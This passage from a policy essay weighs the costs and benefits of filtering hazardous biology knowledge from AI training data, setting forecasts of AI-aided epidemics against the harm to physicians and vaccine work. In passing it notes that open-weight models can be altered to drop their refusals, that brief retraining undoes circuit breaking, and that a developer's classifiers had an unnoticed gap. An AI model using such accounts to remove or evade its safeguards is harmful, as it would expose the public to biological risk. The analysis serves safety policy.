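Supporters of filtering can argue that a rare catastrophe outweighs many small losses. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody can observe. Righetti's report is the most detailed attempt to estimate that probability. It covers the case where a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

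In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11% and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. That increase of 0.9 percentage points is 18 times the 1-in-2,000 reduction that the filter in the example must achieve. Many of these epidemics would also kill far more than 10,000 people. If filtering leads to 6 deaths a year, it would have to prevent only 0.05% of the 12,000 additional deaths to offset them.

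Righetti's ranges are very wide. In the AI scenario, the yearly chance is between 0.15% and nearly 13%, and expected deaths are between about 1,200 and 305,000. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimates, and their overall median for that scenario was 8,000 deaths a year, compared with his 14,000. The experts' own medians rose by only 2,000 deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000. The reviewers had all read a draft of his reasoning, so their rough agreement supports his estimates less than it appears to. But even if the increase is 2,000 deaths, filtering would need to prevent only 0.3% of them.

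However, the scenario does not describe current AI. In the eight-week laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, AI users completed the central tasks no more often than participants without AI. Newer models give better advice, but nobody has shown that they raise success rates by 10 percentage points. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author of the RAND report, as saying AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

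Expert surveys give less consistent results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

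Later forecasts did not match that prediction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters and experts in connection with the laboratory trial, after o3 had passed the test. Its question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% when 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results. The two surveys had different participants, but the first group's figure of 1.5% now looks too high. Perhaps the experts expected an AI that could pass the test to be able to do much more.

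Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would depend on the results of a new trial. The median was 0.3% if 5% of AI users completed the central tasks, 0.7% if a quarter did and 1.3% if half did. A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% means at least 400 more expected deaths a year if each outbreak kills 100,000 people. A filter that leads to 6 deaths a year would need to prevent 1.5% of that increase to offset them.

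But respondents disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of the original respondents put the total risk at 0.005% or less. With 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that is at most 5 expected deaths a year, so even a filter that prevented every human-caused outbreak would not offset the loss of 6 lives a year. Respondents' answers were much closer together in the second survey, after they had seen one another's forecasts, which might reflect either learning or conformity.

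No published estimate isolates the effect of filtering. Righetti lists it among the measures that could substantially reduce the risk but gives no figure. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey considered other measures. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% with safeguards against jailbreaks, a ban on open weights for the most capable models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. That is only 0.1 percentage points above their estimate without such AI, or about 100 extra deaths a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. To offset defenders' losses, a filter added to these measures would have to prevent 6% of this remaining increase, which is much harder than Righetti's figures imply but not impossible.

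The estimates also don't measure the effect of filtering by a single developer. If other companies' unfiltered models are available, attackers and physicians can both switch to them, but attackers have more reason to make the effort. If 90% of attackers and half of physicians switched (these numbers are again invented), the filter's benefit would fall to a tenth of what it was and its harm to half, so the ratio of benefit to harm would fall to a fifth. Filtering could therefore be justified if every major developer did it, even if it wasn't justified for one developer alone.

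There are catastrophes on the defenders' side too. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that kills 2.5 million people, and filtering slows the work on vaccines and drugs enough to add 1% to the deaths. That costs

0.02 × 25,000 = 500 lives a year

which is far more than all the mishandled cases. Filtering would then need to prevent about 4% of Righetti's additional deaths instead of 0.05%. The 1% is a guess, and a filter might cause no such delay, especially if vetted scientists have a fuller model. But anyone who counts unlikely epidemics as a reason to filter also has to count them as a reason to protect the people who develop countermeasures. Anthropic's Jerry Wei was unsure whether a broad filter would be worth its cost to the life sciences.

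### Models that anyone can download

The case for filtering is stronger when the developer releases the model's weights, because few other safeguards last. In a pilot test reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), open-weight models that people had altered to remove their refusals had almost no guardrails.

Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data is harder to restore than knowledge suppressed by other safeguards. When EleutherAI trained its filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers on hazard-related biology, their scores improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. EleutherAI also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to break down when it deals with a hazardous subject, and found that a small amount of further training removed that protection. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid the safeguards that did not involve filtering, but it taught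 the filtered models nothing more about hazards. EleutherAI expects a filter to hold back people who have little suitable data, but not to withstand unlimited retraining.

Leaving hazard knowledge out of a model has less advantage over other safeguards if the attacker can search for the missing text. Search may even make up for the attacker's loss more easily than the physician's, because the attacker already knows which agent to ask about. But a novice attacker still has to find the right papers and reject misleading ones.

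Developers that keep their weights private have more alternatives to filtering, but these can fail too. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Filtering out hazard knowledge would still offer some protection during such a gap. Whether that protection justifies defenders' losses depends on how likely gaps are and how quickly the company finds them.

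### Whether the burden is fair

Comparing the number of lives saved and lost does not show who is harmed. People who raise the objection can accept that filtering saves more people than it harms and still think it unfair that the harm falls on those with the fewest alternatives. The physician loses little himself, but his patients are harmed, especially where there is no toxicologist to call and no specialist hospital nearby. Some of the clinics that depend on open-weight models are in those places.

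These patients may also benefit from filtering, since an epidemic would reach them and might hit them harder than people near a large hospital, but that doesn't make their share of the burden fair. Righetti compares targeted safeguards to seat belts, which made cars safer without banning them. Filtering is different because it burdens a small group of patients for everyone's protection, while a seat belt protects the person who wears it.

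A developer could give these patients' losses extra weight. If each of the 5 lives in the example counted three times, the total loss including skilled attacks would be 16 instead of 6. The required cut would be 1 in 625, still much smaller than the increase of about 1 in 110 in Righetti's scenario. Under his estimates, only a very large weight would therefore justify rejecting filtering as unfair. If the risk is closer to 0.005%, the losses would outweigh the benefit even without extra weight.

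The complaint is stronger when a developer is choosing between filters. In the first example, sparing clinical text reduced the frontline loss from 100 to 10. If the more careful filter hinders attackers just as well, the less careful one causes 90 extra failures without protecting anyone, and the total number of lives saved doesn't justify them. The same is true if the developer could have prevented those failures by adding pages on symptoms and treatment after filtering. Restoring the full model only to registered researchers would not help these patients.

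If sparing clinical text did help attackers, the developer would have to compare the two filters directly. The broad filter leads to 4.5 more deaths a year, so to offset them it would have to lower the yearly chance of a 10,000-death attack by at least 1 in 2,200 more than the filter that spares clinical text. A developer that has never tested its filters on clinical questions cannot know whether the harm to patients brings any added protection.
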